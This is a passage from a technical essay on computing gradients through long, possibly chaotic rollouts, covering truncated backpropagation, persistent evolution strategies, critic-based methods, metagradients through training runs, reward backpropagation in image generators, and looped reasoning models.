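On MNIST digits, a schedule tuned over 100 steps left the training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times higher than did a schedule tuned over 20,000 steps. Classification error differed less, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

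List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, separated the benefit of running a long rollout from the benefit of differentiating through it. They trained networks that predict the next state of a physical system, or correct a conventional solver's prediction, and compared three methods:

- training on single steps from recorded data
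- running the network on its own output for several steps, but stopping the derivatives after each step
- running it in the same way and carrying the derivatives through the whole run.

When the network corrected a solver, running it on its own output during training reduced the error by an average of 33 percent compared with single-step training, even without carrying derivatives through the steps. The error fell because the network saw its own mistakes and learned to correct them. Carrying the derivatives through helped further, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It reports an average improvement of 92 percent over single-step training in one place and a further gain of 15 percent on top of the 33 in another. When the network made the whole prediction itself, running it on its own output gave a 41 percent gain, and carrying the derivatives through gave a further 30 percent.

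They also varied the length of the training runs on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test case in which a small difference grows by a factor of e about every 12 steps. When the gradient was stopped between steps, results got worse for runs longer than 6 steps. A 6-step run contains 21 pairs of a network output and a loss it affects, and the stopped gradient covers only 6 of them. With full derivatives, training worked for runs of up to 18 steps, and splitting the backpropagation chain into two or three parts brought no real improvement.

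So the long products can still be worth keeping for a while in a chaotic system. The equation's exponent implies that a difference grows only about fourfold in 18 steps, so these gradients were far from huge. List and colleagues add that a partly trained network can be more chaotic than the system it imitates, and recommend starting with short runs and lengthening them gradually. Their networks also had a correct target at every step, which makes truncation much less harmful than it would be for an agent scored only at the end.

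### Random cuts with compensating weights

One way to remove the bias is to cut at random places and give more weight to the derivatives that survive. Tallec and Ollivier (2017) do this in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*. At each backward step, the program stops the derivative with probability c and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − c). Because the survival probability 1 − c and the weight 1/(1 − c) multiply to 1, the derivative's average contribution equals its original value over any number of steps.

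For the drone, c = 0.1 gives segments that average 10 steps. The derivative of the overheating cost reaches the burst in one rollout out of 194, and there it is multiplied by 194. That rollout contributes −1,940 and the others contribute nothing, so the average is the correct −10. The typical error of a single rollout is about 139, and averaging about 19,000 rollouts reduces it to 1.

If the probability c of a cut is constant and segments average 10 steps, the weights grow exponentially with distance, to about 10²³ for an effect 500 steps away. Tallec and Ollivier therefore lower the probability of a cut the longer the current segment has lasted. With the same average segment length and one of their settings, the weight is about 48 after 50 steps and 20,000 after 500.

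On the influence balancing task, training converged in all five runs with segments averaging 16 steps, whereas it had diverged with fixed segments of 100 steps. The gain on real text was small. A network predicting the next character reached 1.40 bits per character on the test data, compared with 1.43 under ordinary truncation.

This method doesn't solve the problem of chaos, because its estimates average to the full gradient, including the exploding products, and its weights make those products larger. The paper says that the derivatives stay under control if the system's memory decays, which is the opposite of chaos. The forward method from *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* has the same limitation. It randomly compresses the accumulated derivative to avoid a backward pass through the rollout, but it still multiplies the Jacobians.

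### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the Jacobians, but they also have truncation bias if each update covers only part of a rollout. In truncated evolution strategies, the program perturbs the parameters, runs K steps, and multiplies the loss by that perturbation. The estimate ignores earlier perturbations, so it misses effects that appear only after a perturbation's K steps have ended.

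Vicol and colleagues fix this with a running total. Their method, *persistent evolution strategies* (PES), keeps many copies of the system and works as follows:

1. Draw a new random perturbation ε for each copy and add it to that copy's running total ξ.
2. Run the copy for K steps with parameters θ + ε, starting from where it last stopped.
3. Multiply the loss from those K steps by ξ/σ², where σ is the size of the perturbations, and average over the copies.
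4. Use this average as the gradient, update θ, and continue with the next segment. Reset the states and totals only when the rollout ends.

In the drone example with K = 10, the burst happens in segment 1 and lowers the reward in segment 6. A perturbation ε₁ in segment 1 changes that reward by −10ε₁. Truncated evolution strategies multiply this change by ε₆, which is independent of ε₁, so the product averages to zero. PES multiplies it by ε₁ + … + ε₆. The ε₁ term gives −10ε₁², which averages to −10 after division by σ², and the other terms average to zero.

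The same reasoning applies to any number of segments. A loss can depend only on the perturbations applied so far, and the running total includes all of them. The estimate is therefore unbiased for a smoothed loss, which averages the original loss over separate perturbations in each segment. It is also unbiased for the original loss if that loss is quadratic. Both results assume that θ stays fixed during the rollout. In practice θ changes after every segment, so the states and totals partly reflect older parameters. Vicol and colleagues recommend small learning rates to limit the resulting error.

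The running total adds noise. For a small recurrent network processing 10,000 characters of text, the variance of the gradient estimate first fell as the number of segments increased, then grew in proportion to that number. Adding the exact gradient of the latest segment reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100, but this requires a differentiable system.

The most informative of the PES experiments is a small regression problem with a jagged loss, because it separates failures caused by the jaggedness from those caused by truncation bias. Truncated backpropagation got stuck, and so did an exact forward calculation of the gradient, which has no truncation bias. Truncated evolution strategies got further because they smooth the loss, but truncation bias kept them from reaching the solution. PES smooths the loss and avoids the bias, and it found a much better solution.

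PES also trained a learned optimizer over 1,000 steps in segments of 4, and reached lower and more consistent losses than truncated evolution strategies. On a simulated swimming robot, it matched evolution strategies run on full rollouts, while truncated evolution strategies failed.

Two groups independently found a simpler variant that draws one perturbation per rollout and reuses it in every segment, which makes the running total unnecessary. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) reports that PES works well with 10 to 100 segments but works poorly with more. The variance of ES-Single doesn't depend on the number of segments, and it outperformed PES on every task tested. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) proves, under a simplifying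 assumption about the loss, that using one perturbation per rollout gives the lowest variance in a family of methods that includes PES. It also reports training up to 5 to 60 times faster than other methods on some tasks.

Both variants allow updates before a rollout ends, but their estimates are no more precise than those from a full rollout. The variance of these estimates still grows with the number of parameters, as in ordinary evolution strategies.

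### A learned value function at the cut

A program can also replace the deleted terms with a prediction. *Short-horizon actor-critic* (SHAC), introduced by Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, runs a simulated robot for a short window of h steps and maximizes

r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γ^(h−1) r(h−1) + γ^h V(s(h)).

Here r(t) is the reward at step t of the window, and V is a critic's prediction of the discounted return from the final state. The program differentiates through the h steps and through V, so the longest product contains about h Jacobians. The next window starts where the last one ended.

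The critic learns from the rewards in each window plus its own prediction for the window's last state. Information about a later penalty therefore spreads backwards over many rounds of training, first to the states just before the penalty and then to earlier ones, without the need to backpropagate derivatives over that whole distance.

For the drone, a critic that has learned the penalty for an overheated motor gives a derivative near −10, ignoring discounting, which brings the total to about −9. If the critic captures only 5 percent of the penalty, the total is +0.5, and the sign is wrong again. The sign is right if the critic captures more than 10 percent. The critic replaces truncation bias with its own error, which training can reduce. But the gradient uses the *slope* of V, which can be inaccurate even when the critic predicts returns quite accurately.

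Xu and colleagues tested SHAC on simulated robots, mostly on 1,000-step tasks with 32-step windows. For a humanoid, the full gradient over 1,000 steps exceeded 10⁶. Training with short windows but no critic did not produce a reasonable policy. With plain backpropagation over 128-step windows, the Ant learned to lean forward and stay there, much like the lunge that Metz and colleagues found.

With the critic, SHAC learned better policies than PPO on all the tasks. The largest gain was on a pair of legs driven by 152 simulated muscles, where SHAC reached PPO's level in about 35 minutes, more than 17 times faster. In the Ant experiments of Metz and colleagues, by contrast, PPO easily beat every attempt with pathwise gradients. The critic probably explains much of the difference, but Xu and colleagues also built their own simulator with softened contacts, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

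They tried windows of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps on the Ant, and 16 and 32 worked best. They attribute the poorer results of shorter windows to worse value estimates, and those of longer windows to a noisier objective. However, they kept the amount of data per update constant by running fewer simulations in parallel as the windows grew, from 512 down to 16, so the longest windows also had the fewest rollouts to average over.

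Later work has kept the windows short. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025), which extends the approach to policies that take images as input, still collects data in 32-step segments.

### Long-range information against usable variance

Ordinary truncation includes an effect D steps away only if the window is longer than D. Under chaos, the number of rollouts needed grows with the window length K as e^(2λK). For λ = 0.1, this factor is about 55 for a 20-step window, 22,000 for 50 steps and 500 million for 100 steps. A good window exists only if the important effects arrive before noise dominates the gradient. This probably explains the narrow band on the Ant, although Metz and colleagues didn't compare its position with the robot's Lyapunov exponent.

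The remedies differ in how they treat the drone's delayed cost and in what limits them under chaos:

| Method | Average gradient for the drone | Main limit in a chaotic rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | −9 | Noise grows exponentially with the horizon |
| Truncation at 10 steps | +1 | The sign stays wrong with any amount of data |
| Random truncation | −9 | Same exponential noise, plus noise from the weights |
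| PES | −9 | Noise grows with the number of parameters and, in long rollouts, of segments |
| One perturbation per rollout | −9 | Noise grows with the number of parameters |
| Value function at the cut | 1 minus the critic's estimate of the cost | Accuracy of the critic's slope |

Random truncation therefore removes the bias but brings back the variance. The evolution-strategies methods avoid the exponential growth, but like evolution strategies in general, they scale poorly with the number of parameters and optimize a smoothed objective.

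The value function works best for robots, and it is a counterexample to premise 3, that every alternative drops distant effects, changes the objective or needs too much computation. It predicts distant effects instead of dropping them, and it needs little enough computation to train a humanoid. But the prediction is only as good as the data the critic was trained on and the inputs it receives. If the drone's state doesn't include motor temperature, the critic can't distinguish an overheated drone from a cool one, and the gradient again favours the burst.

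## Long computations through which backpropagation works

Score-function gradients, truncation and critics all leave the dynamics of a rollout unchanged. Engineers can also change the dynamics, which sometimes lets ordinary backpropagation work through long computations. A network with 100 layers is a 100-step process in which every step has its own parameters, and backpropagation trains such networks routinely. Researchers have also computed useful pathwise gradients through all 50 steps of an image generator and through training runs of about 2,000 updates. These successes suggest that chaos depends on the particular system, not just on the length of the computation, and that designers can often avoid it.

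### Three means of stability

One approach keeps every Jacobian close to the identity matrix, which leaves small differences as they are. A *residual connection* does this by making each step add a correction to the state instead of replacing it:

s(t+1) = s(t) + g(s(t), θ).

The Jacobian of each step is the identity plus the Jacobian of the correction g. If a small change in the state changes the correction by at most ε times as much, one step magnifies a difference by at most 1 + ε, and T steps by at most (1 + ε)^T. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 2.7 after 100 steps but about 21,000 after 1,000. Longer computations therefore need a smaller ε to keep the limit low.

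Gated recurrent networks use a learned gate z between 0 and 1. In a GRU, each component of the new state is z times its old value plus (1 − z) times a freshly computed one. If z stays at 0.99, about 37 percent of the original value remains after 100 steps. But the freshly computed value also depends on the old state, and differences between states can grow through that dependence, so gated networks can still be chaotic.

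A process can also contract towards its result. If every step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most c, where c is below 1, then all starting states lead to the same fixed point, and the gradient term from n steps back shrinks at least as fast as c^n. For example, the process s(t+1) = 0.5·s(t) + θ settles at 2θ, so the true derivative is 2. Differentiating only the last step gives 1, the last two steps give 1.5, and the last ten give 1.998, so truncation causes little error here. However, less than 0.1 percent of the starting state is left after ten steps, so the designer has to supply any important input again at every step.

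Every step must shrink every disturbance to at most c times its size. The row of 23 units in the influence balancing task also settles at a fixed point, but its c is about 0.998. After 40 steps, the bound on the remaining terms has shrunk by less than a tenth, which is why truncation could fail so badly on a stable system.

The third approach penalizes sensitivity by adding a term to the loss that grows when nearby rollouts separate. This trades some reward for stability and suits agents whose designers can't rebuild the environment. It doesn't guarantee stability, because a large enough reward can still outweigh a large penalty.

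### Differentiating through a whole training run

A training run is a long rollout with each update as one step. Plain gradient descent has the residual form, because each step adds an update to the current weights. With learning rate η, the Jacobian of a step is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each step multiplies a small difference in the weights along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the difference grows only if the loss curves downwards in that direction or if ηh exceeds 2.

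In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) differentiated through training runs to compute *metagradients*, the rates at which a trained model's performance changes with a choice made before training, such as the weight of one training example. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few and recreates the others by repeating parts of the run exactly. For a run of T updates, the memory it needs and the number of times it repeats each update grow only with the logarithm of T.

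With standard training routines, these exact metagradients were often infinite and generally no help, as the argument from chaos would predict. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for routines that behaved better. They needed a measure that didn't rely on the metagradient itself, and defined *metasmoothness*. Let f(z) be the final performance under the choices z, and let v be a random direction. Three training runs, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv, give the slope of f over two neighbouring intervals:

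slope 1 = [f(z + hv) − f(z)] / h,
slope 2 = [f(z + 2hv) − f(z + hv)] / h.

The measure is |slope 2 − slope 1| / h, and a small value means that the slope is steady.

In practice they used a version calculated from the trained parameters instead of the performance. Each parameter counts +1 if it moves in the same direction over both intervals and −1 if it doesn't, with more weight for parameters that move further overall. If the parameters that agree carry 90 percent of the weight, the score is 0.8. Because h is a finite distance, the score indicates whether a slope continues far enough to follow.

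They then tried a fixed menu of changes on ResNet-9, a small image classifier. Three of them consistently raised the score:

- making the network wider
- normalizing signals before each nonlinearity instead of after it
- scaling down the final output.

Some experiments also replaced max pooling with averaging. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several values and can switch abruptly between them. The Adam optimizer divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so a tiny constant was added under the root. The smoothest routines lost little accuracy, and the score predicted well how much metagradients could change a model's loss.

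| Task | Updates differentiated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing captioned images for an image–text model | Last 325 of 3,125 | About twice the previous best method's gain over unselected data |
| Choosing instruction data for a 2-billion-parameter language model | Last 150 | 36.7 percent on a reasoning test, against 35.2 with all the data |
| Corrupting 2.5 percent of an image classifier's training data | Whole run | Accuracy fell from 92 to 78 percent |
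| Setting an image classifier's learning rates | Whole run | Matched the best of more than 1,000 hand-designed schedules |

In the two data-selection tasks, the derivative covers only part of the training run. In the image–text task, the example weights enter at a single update, number 2,800, so the derivative passes through only the 325 updates after it. Engstrom and colleagues chose that update partly to make the routine as metasmooth as possible. They then used the resulting derivative to estimate each example's value throughout the run.

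The corruption experiment is a better test of whether backpropagation works through long computations. The altered images are in the data from the start, so the derivative covers the whole run, which is either 1,920 or 2,880 updates because the paper gives two epoch counts. The best earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Each step of the new attack started from a freshly initialized model and a new data order, so its success can't come from the quirks of one run.

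In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested the accuracy of metagradients by using them to predict how a model's loss on test examples would change if a random 1 percent of the training data were removed, then retraining the model without that data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for the 2-billion-parameter language model. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on the language model. Removing 1 percent of the data is a large change, and a derivative accurate only for tiny changes could not have predicted its effect.

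But these predictions are for a smooth training routine with all random draws held fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard routines are not smooth, and that no predictor of this kind can work well on them. Their experiments therefore show that useful derivatives exist for carefully prepared runs, but not how many ordinary runs have them.

The exploding gradients that Metz and colleagues found in learned optimizers are consistent with this, since they appeared only at some settings. Engstrom and colleagues searched for settings where training was smooth and used those. They report that a much larger or smaller maximum learning rate made training non-smooth again. Reweighting data also leaves the update rule unchanged, while training an optimizer changes the rule and can move it into an unstable region.

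Several groups built on the method in 2026. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward models, which learn to score chatbot answers as people would. The group learned weights for about 155,000 human judgements, aiming for good performance on science, mathematics and coding. The loss on unseen judgements in these fields fell from 0.663 to 0.557.

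Driss and colleagues often saved computation by splitting a run into 10 or 20 segments and updating the weights after each one, so each derivative spanned only one segment. Segments of one or a few updates did much worse, as the evidence on short-horizon bias would suggest. The researchers think this may explain some earlier failures of data weighting.

*GUILD* (2026) uses metagradients through the training of a robot's policy to decide which demonstrations to collect. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) combines metagradients with score-function gradients to train one model to write training text for another. A metagradient through the second model's training supplies the reward, and a score-function method uses that reward to train the first. The method needed Adam as the second model's optimizer even when that model's training lasted a single update, so the choice of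 optimizer evidently matters for reasons besides stability over long runs.

### Rewards sent back through an image generator

Flow models, close relatives of diffusion models, predict a velocity v that carries a noisy image towards a clean one. Each sampling step moves the image a little way along this velocity, so the step has the residual form. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) gives its Jacobian as

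I − Δσ · ∂v/∂x,

where Δσ is the change in noise level over the step. The noise level falls from 1 to 0 over the whole process, however many steps it takes. If ∂v/∂x stretches differences by a factor of at most L, the product of all the Jacobians is at most e^L. Taking more steps makes each one gentler and leaves this limit unchanged. The limit can still be high, since L = 10 allows growth by a factor of 22,000.

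Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through all 50 steps of a generator made better use of each sample than a score-function method. But the gradient exploded as they backpropagated through more of the final steps, and the results got worse beyond 10 steps. Clipping the gradient recovered only part of the lost performance. Backpropagating through only the last step gave the best results for a given amount of computation.

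*EasyTune* (2026) reports that gradients vanish rather than explode in a generator of human motion. The product of Jacobians decays towards zero, so the early steps receive almost no gradient. Whether gradients explode therefore depends on the model, even among generators that work the same way.

Memory is another reason to backpropagate through only the last steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) estimates that plain backpropagation through 50 steps would need about 1 terabyte, compared with 20 gigabytes for ordinary training. The method avoids this by training small add-on matrices and recomputing intermediate results. With these savings, backpropagating through all 50 steps was possible, but it made the generator produce the same image whatever the prompt. Choosing the number of steps to backpropagate through at random, between 0 and 50, worked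 best. Unlike Tallec and Ollivier's random cuts, this method's cuts have no compensating weights, so the gradient favours late steps.

The repeated image is weak evidence of chaos, because Clark and colleagues' truncated methods also eventually collapsed to very similar, high-scoring images. Some images score highly by exploiting flaws in the scoring model, and an effective optimizer will find them. Truncation may help partly because it makes the optimizer's search less thorough.

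Early sampling steps settle the layout of an image, and the last ones refine its texture. If training differentiates only the last step, the gradient contains no information about how a different layout would have scored. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows formally that steps before the point where differentiation begins receive no guidance from the reward.

The early steps still change, because all the steps share the same parameters. Clark and colleagues showed this by applying the trained adjustments during only part of the sampling process. The adjustments affected the whole process, and it was important to apply them both early and late. So a gradient from the last step can improve an image's composition, but only as a side effect.

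Backpropagating through a few more steps can help. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which tunes a video generator, the overall score rose from 53.16 with one step to 54.36 with two, 55.05 with three and 55.38 with four. The last gain was close to the variation between repeated runs, while peak memory grew from 56 to 75 gigabytes.

*LeapAlign* (2026) uses a shortcut to backpropagate to the early steps. It generates an image normally, picks two random moments in the process, and predicts one leap from the first moment to the second and another from there to the finished image. Training backpropagates through these two leaps and scales down very large gradient terms. But a leap over a long interval can land far from the image that the real sampler produced. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, the gradient then becomes unreliable and training destabilizes.

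**Leaving out some of the Jacobians.** *Adjoint Matching* (2024) treats the fine-tuned generator as the original one plus a learned correction. An exact backward pass would involve the derivatives of both, but the method drops the terms containing derivatives of the correction and trains the correction to match a target computed from the remaining terms. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the result is generally not the true pathwise gradient, but that the best correction is still a fixed point of training because the dropped terms cancel at that point.

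This also helps stability, because the remaining Jacobians belong to the original generator, whose parameters stay fixed during training. The correction can still move images into regions where those Jacobians are larger, but it can't add unstable derivatives of its own.

A flow model's sampler is normally deterministic, so a score-function method has no probabilities to work with. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness to each step, which turns the step into a random action, and *LaDi-RL* (2026) describes this conversion. Training then needs no product of Jacobians.

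The original scheme gives every step the same reward, the score of the finished image. *DenseGRPO* (2026) instead estimates the score before and after each step by completing the image deterministically from both points. If the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the step earns 0.1. These rewards add up to the total improvement over the starting point. The extra sampling this requires is practical because the process takes a few dozen steps and can resume from any intermediate image.

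### Models that reason in loops

Some language models apply the same block of layers several times before they produce each token. This adds computation without adding parameters, and backpropagation through the repetitions is backpropagation through time. The models usually feed the original input into every loop and rescale the state at the end, which helps keep the state stable.

Small puzzle-solving models use the same idea. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two networks that update at different rates. With 27 million parameters, it scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million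 parameters and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than most large language models at the time.

Both models run many more loops than they backpropagate through. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that HRM backpropagates through only the last update of each network and treats earlier states as constants. TRM backpropagates through the last update of its answer and the reasoning updates just before it. The difference in their scores can't be attributed to this longer gradient alone, because TRM also changed the architecture and averaged its parameters over time. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) excludes the early loops from backpropagation, arguing that their gradients accumulate noise and make training unstable.

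In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison, with nearly 600 training runs of looped language models. They varied how many loops the model runs and how many of them backpropagation passes through, up to 16 of each, as well as model size and the amount of training data. They then fitted a formula to the results for how many ordinary copies of the looped block the loops are worth.

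Differentiating a loop takes twice as much computation as running it, so the two settings in each equal-compute pair in the table use the same amount of computation per training token in the looped block. The last column shows values calculated from the fitted formula.

| Loops run | Loops differentiated | Relative cost | Equivalent copies of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 1.36 |
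| 4 | 4 | 12 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 8 | 24 | 2.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 | 2.64 |

Running fewer loops and backpropagating through all of them is better in every case than running more loops and truncating backpropagation, and direct comparisons at equal computation gave the same result. Truncation helps only if the number of loops is fixed in advance, because the computation it saves can then go into a larger model and more data. The advantage of full backpropagation also shrinks as the number of loops grows.

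Nothing in this study suggests that gradients exploded over 16 loops, which amount to at least 64 layers. But it is limited evidence about long horizons, because the formula levels off at about three copies of the block, so these models gain little from looping further. Xiong and colleagues found that when model size can be chosen freely, the most efficient use of computation is not to loop. A 344-million-parameter model with two fully differentiated loops had a slightly lower loss than a 471-million-parameter model without loops (2.36 against 2.37), but it took 8 percent more computation.

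A looped model that settles on an answer could run for much longer. Near a fixed point, almost all of the gradient comes from the last few loops, so differentiating only those is accurate and takes little compute. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes recent models of this kind. One learns dynamics whose fixed points are solutions to the puzzle, and another enforces convergence to a stable equilibrium. HRM's short gradient would be justified for the same reason if its state had settled and each loop contracted strongly, but running many loops doesn't guarantee either condition.

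### When the stable system is the wrong one

In all three cases, the designer controls every step of the computation, whereas someone training a robot or a drone controls only the policy's part of each step and the environment determines the rest. They can train on a more stable substitute for the real system, but improvements on the substitute may not carry over.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this by taking the corrupted images they had designed against a metasmooth training routine and adding them to the data for a standard one. Accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 percent, so about three-quarters of the effect carried over. Driss and colleagues had similar success learning data weights on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and using them to train models of up to 7 billion. These results are encouraging, but the substitute and the real system had nearly the same structure. A robot simulator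 with softened contacts can differ from a real floor in ways that matter more.

Some tasks also require chaos, because only a chaotic network can imitate a chaotic process. For example, if an agent learns to swim inside a learned model of turbulent water, the model has to produce currents that keep changing. In a contracting model, the currents would all settle into the same pattern, so the agent would train in conditions unlike real turbulence.

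Training can also create instability. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps for policies from three training methods in each of seven simulated control tasks. A controller that did nothing had an exponent of zero in every task. Two of the methods produced stable policies for the three simplest tasks, which involved a sliding point or a pole on a cart. But all three methods produced chaotic policies for a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. In one walking task, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed the motion after about 50 steps.

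A robot that balances well may still be unstable. A policy trained with Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of 1,000 for keeping the walker standing, yet it had the largest exponent of the method's seven policies. This is probably because the reward depends on posture, not stillness, so the robot can keep shifting irregularly within a range of good postures. Small disturbances then grow until they fill that range, while barely reducing the reward.

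The same study added a sensitivity penalty to Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. The modified version generates three imagined rollouts from the same state and adds the variance between them to the loss.

| Task | Exponent | Exponent with penalty | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
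| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole, swinging up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, mostly with little loss of reward, but it became negative only for the point mass. For the standing walker, a difference of one ten-thousandth now takes about 141 steps to grow to full size instead of 55, which is still too fast for a 1,000-step gradient to be usable. Each average comes from three training runs, so the smaller changes could be chance.

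The penalty is also an imperfect measure of chaos. The three imagined futures receive different random draws, so their variance includes noise as well as sensitivity to small differences. The penalty did achieve its purpose of making the policies more robust. With noisy sensors, the penalized policies did better in four of six tasks and about equally well in the other two.

Dreamer V3 trains its policy with score-function gradients, so the experiment doesn't test whether the penalty would make pathwise gradients usable. Pathwise gradients might not need the penalty over Dreamer's short imagined rollouts, because even at the standing walker's original exponent, a small difference grows only about 13-fold in 15 steps.

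## Whether language-model agents behave chaotically

Premise 4 is that the agents that matter have chaotic dynamics. Applying it to language models first requires a definition of "chaotic" that fits text. The robots and pendulums in the earlier sections have continuous states, so two of them can start arbitrarily close together. A language-model agent writes tokens, so any two different texts differ by at least one whole token.

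### Chaos in a system that writes tokens

To produce a token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from the text so far. It then converts the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

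Greedy decoding can't be chaotic in the strict sense. A model reads a limited number of tokens at once, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a fixed rule must eventually return to an earlier input and repeat itself. This is a technicality, since the same is true of any weather simulation on a digital computer. A more serious problem is that the Lyapunov exponent describes how a tiny difference grows, and the difference between two different texts is never tiny.

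Two runs at temperature 1 usually diverge within a few tokens because of sampling noise, so a test for chaos again has to use the same random draws for both. Suppose a model chooses between two words by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and taking the first word if the number is below 0.6. A small training update raises this threshold to 0.601. With the same draw, the old and new models choose different words only if the number falls between 0.6 and 0.601, which happens on average once in a thousand tokens. If every token were like this, about 37 percent of 1,000-token texts would stay identical. The rest would diverge at some point and might end quite differently.

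The expected return can change by at most the share of texts that diverge, multiplied by the gap between the best and worst return. An update a thousand times smaller would make only 0.1 percent of the texts diverge. Sampling tokens therefore limits how much a small parameter change can alter the expected return, much as Gaussian noise in a robot's actions does. However, the bound for tokens grows in proportion to the horizon, while the bound for Gaussian noise grows with its square root. Greedy decoding has no such limit, because a tiny change at a near-tie switches the token with certainty.

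The answer also depends on whether one compares hidden states, texts or outcomes. Rounding can change a hidden state without changing the token, and two coding agents can write different programs that pass the same tests. Training uses only the score, so premise 4 depends mostly on outcomes.

### Small changes inside the model

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. They added a random vector of length about 0.0004 to the numbers representing the prompt, then had the model answer using greedy decoding.

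In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs began with the same tokens. While the tokens matched, the difference between the runs' hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank, so the exponent was negative. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged until the distance between them levelled off.

Jaca and colleagues then limited how many earlier tokens the model could use and counted the tokens it generated before two runs first differed.

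| Window of earlier tokens | First difference |
|---|---|
| One token | Never |
| Very small | Almost at once |
| Intermediate | Never |
| Large enough to keep the prompt in view | Consistently, but after a delay |

At intermediate sizes, identical tokens soon filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt, so no difference remained. Writing a token works against chaos because it reduces the hidden state to one of about 150,000 options and discards any difference too small to change the choice. A difference of a billionth doubles at every step in the logistic map, but in a language model it survives only in the stored record of earlier tokens, where it may still flip a token at each later step.

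The study also measured which parts of the model magnify small differences. Attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, can do so at every depth, and so can feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Normalization layers, which rescale the hidden state to a standard size, damp the differences, while residual connections carry them onward. Over the whole network, a difference grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. But this growth happens within the computation of a single token, and chaos in a rollout would require differences to grow from one token to the next.

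Jaca and colleagues could not fit a robust Lyapunov exponent because the distance between runs stayed low and then jumped, which an exponential curve fits poorly. They still interpret the jumps as a sign of chaos, but the jumps look more like the ball at the top edge of a wall, where a single step produces the whole difference. Once a token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts, so the distance between them is little evidence of whether small differences grow or shrink.

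Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied far smaller changes, close to the limits of a computer's number format. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. They found three regimes:

- The smallest changes vanish in rounding, and the output stays exactly the same.
- Somewhat larger changes set off rounding errors, which move the output erratically and by similar amounts whatever the direction of the change.
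- Still larger changes have their proper effect, and rounding hardly matters.

When the input moved in minute steps, the median change in the output was exactly zero, but the average change per unit of input was between 260,000 and 8.8 million. The averages are large because the jumps in the output, though rare and small, are divided by a minute step. For three of the four combinations of model and question set, the maximum drift was below 0.0004, and the gap between the two leading tokens' scores stayed the same to four decimal places.

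To test whether rounding could change a token, the researchers adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until two tokens had almost equal scores, then varied it by up to a hundred-millionth. The top-scoring token differed between neighbouring points about 16 percent of the time, in hundreds of disconnected patches. So rounding can change the token when scores are nearly tied, but the experiment doesn't show how often near-ties occur. Averaging helped here, as it did with the Ant's return. About 100 evaluations with slight random noise gave a steady estimate of the model's sensitivity.

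### Rounding errors in ordinary use

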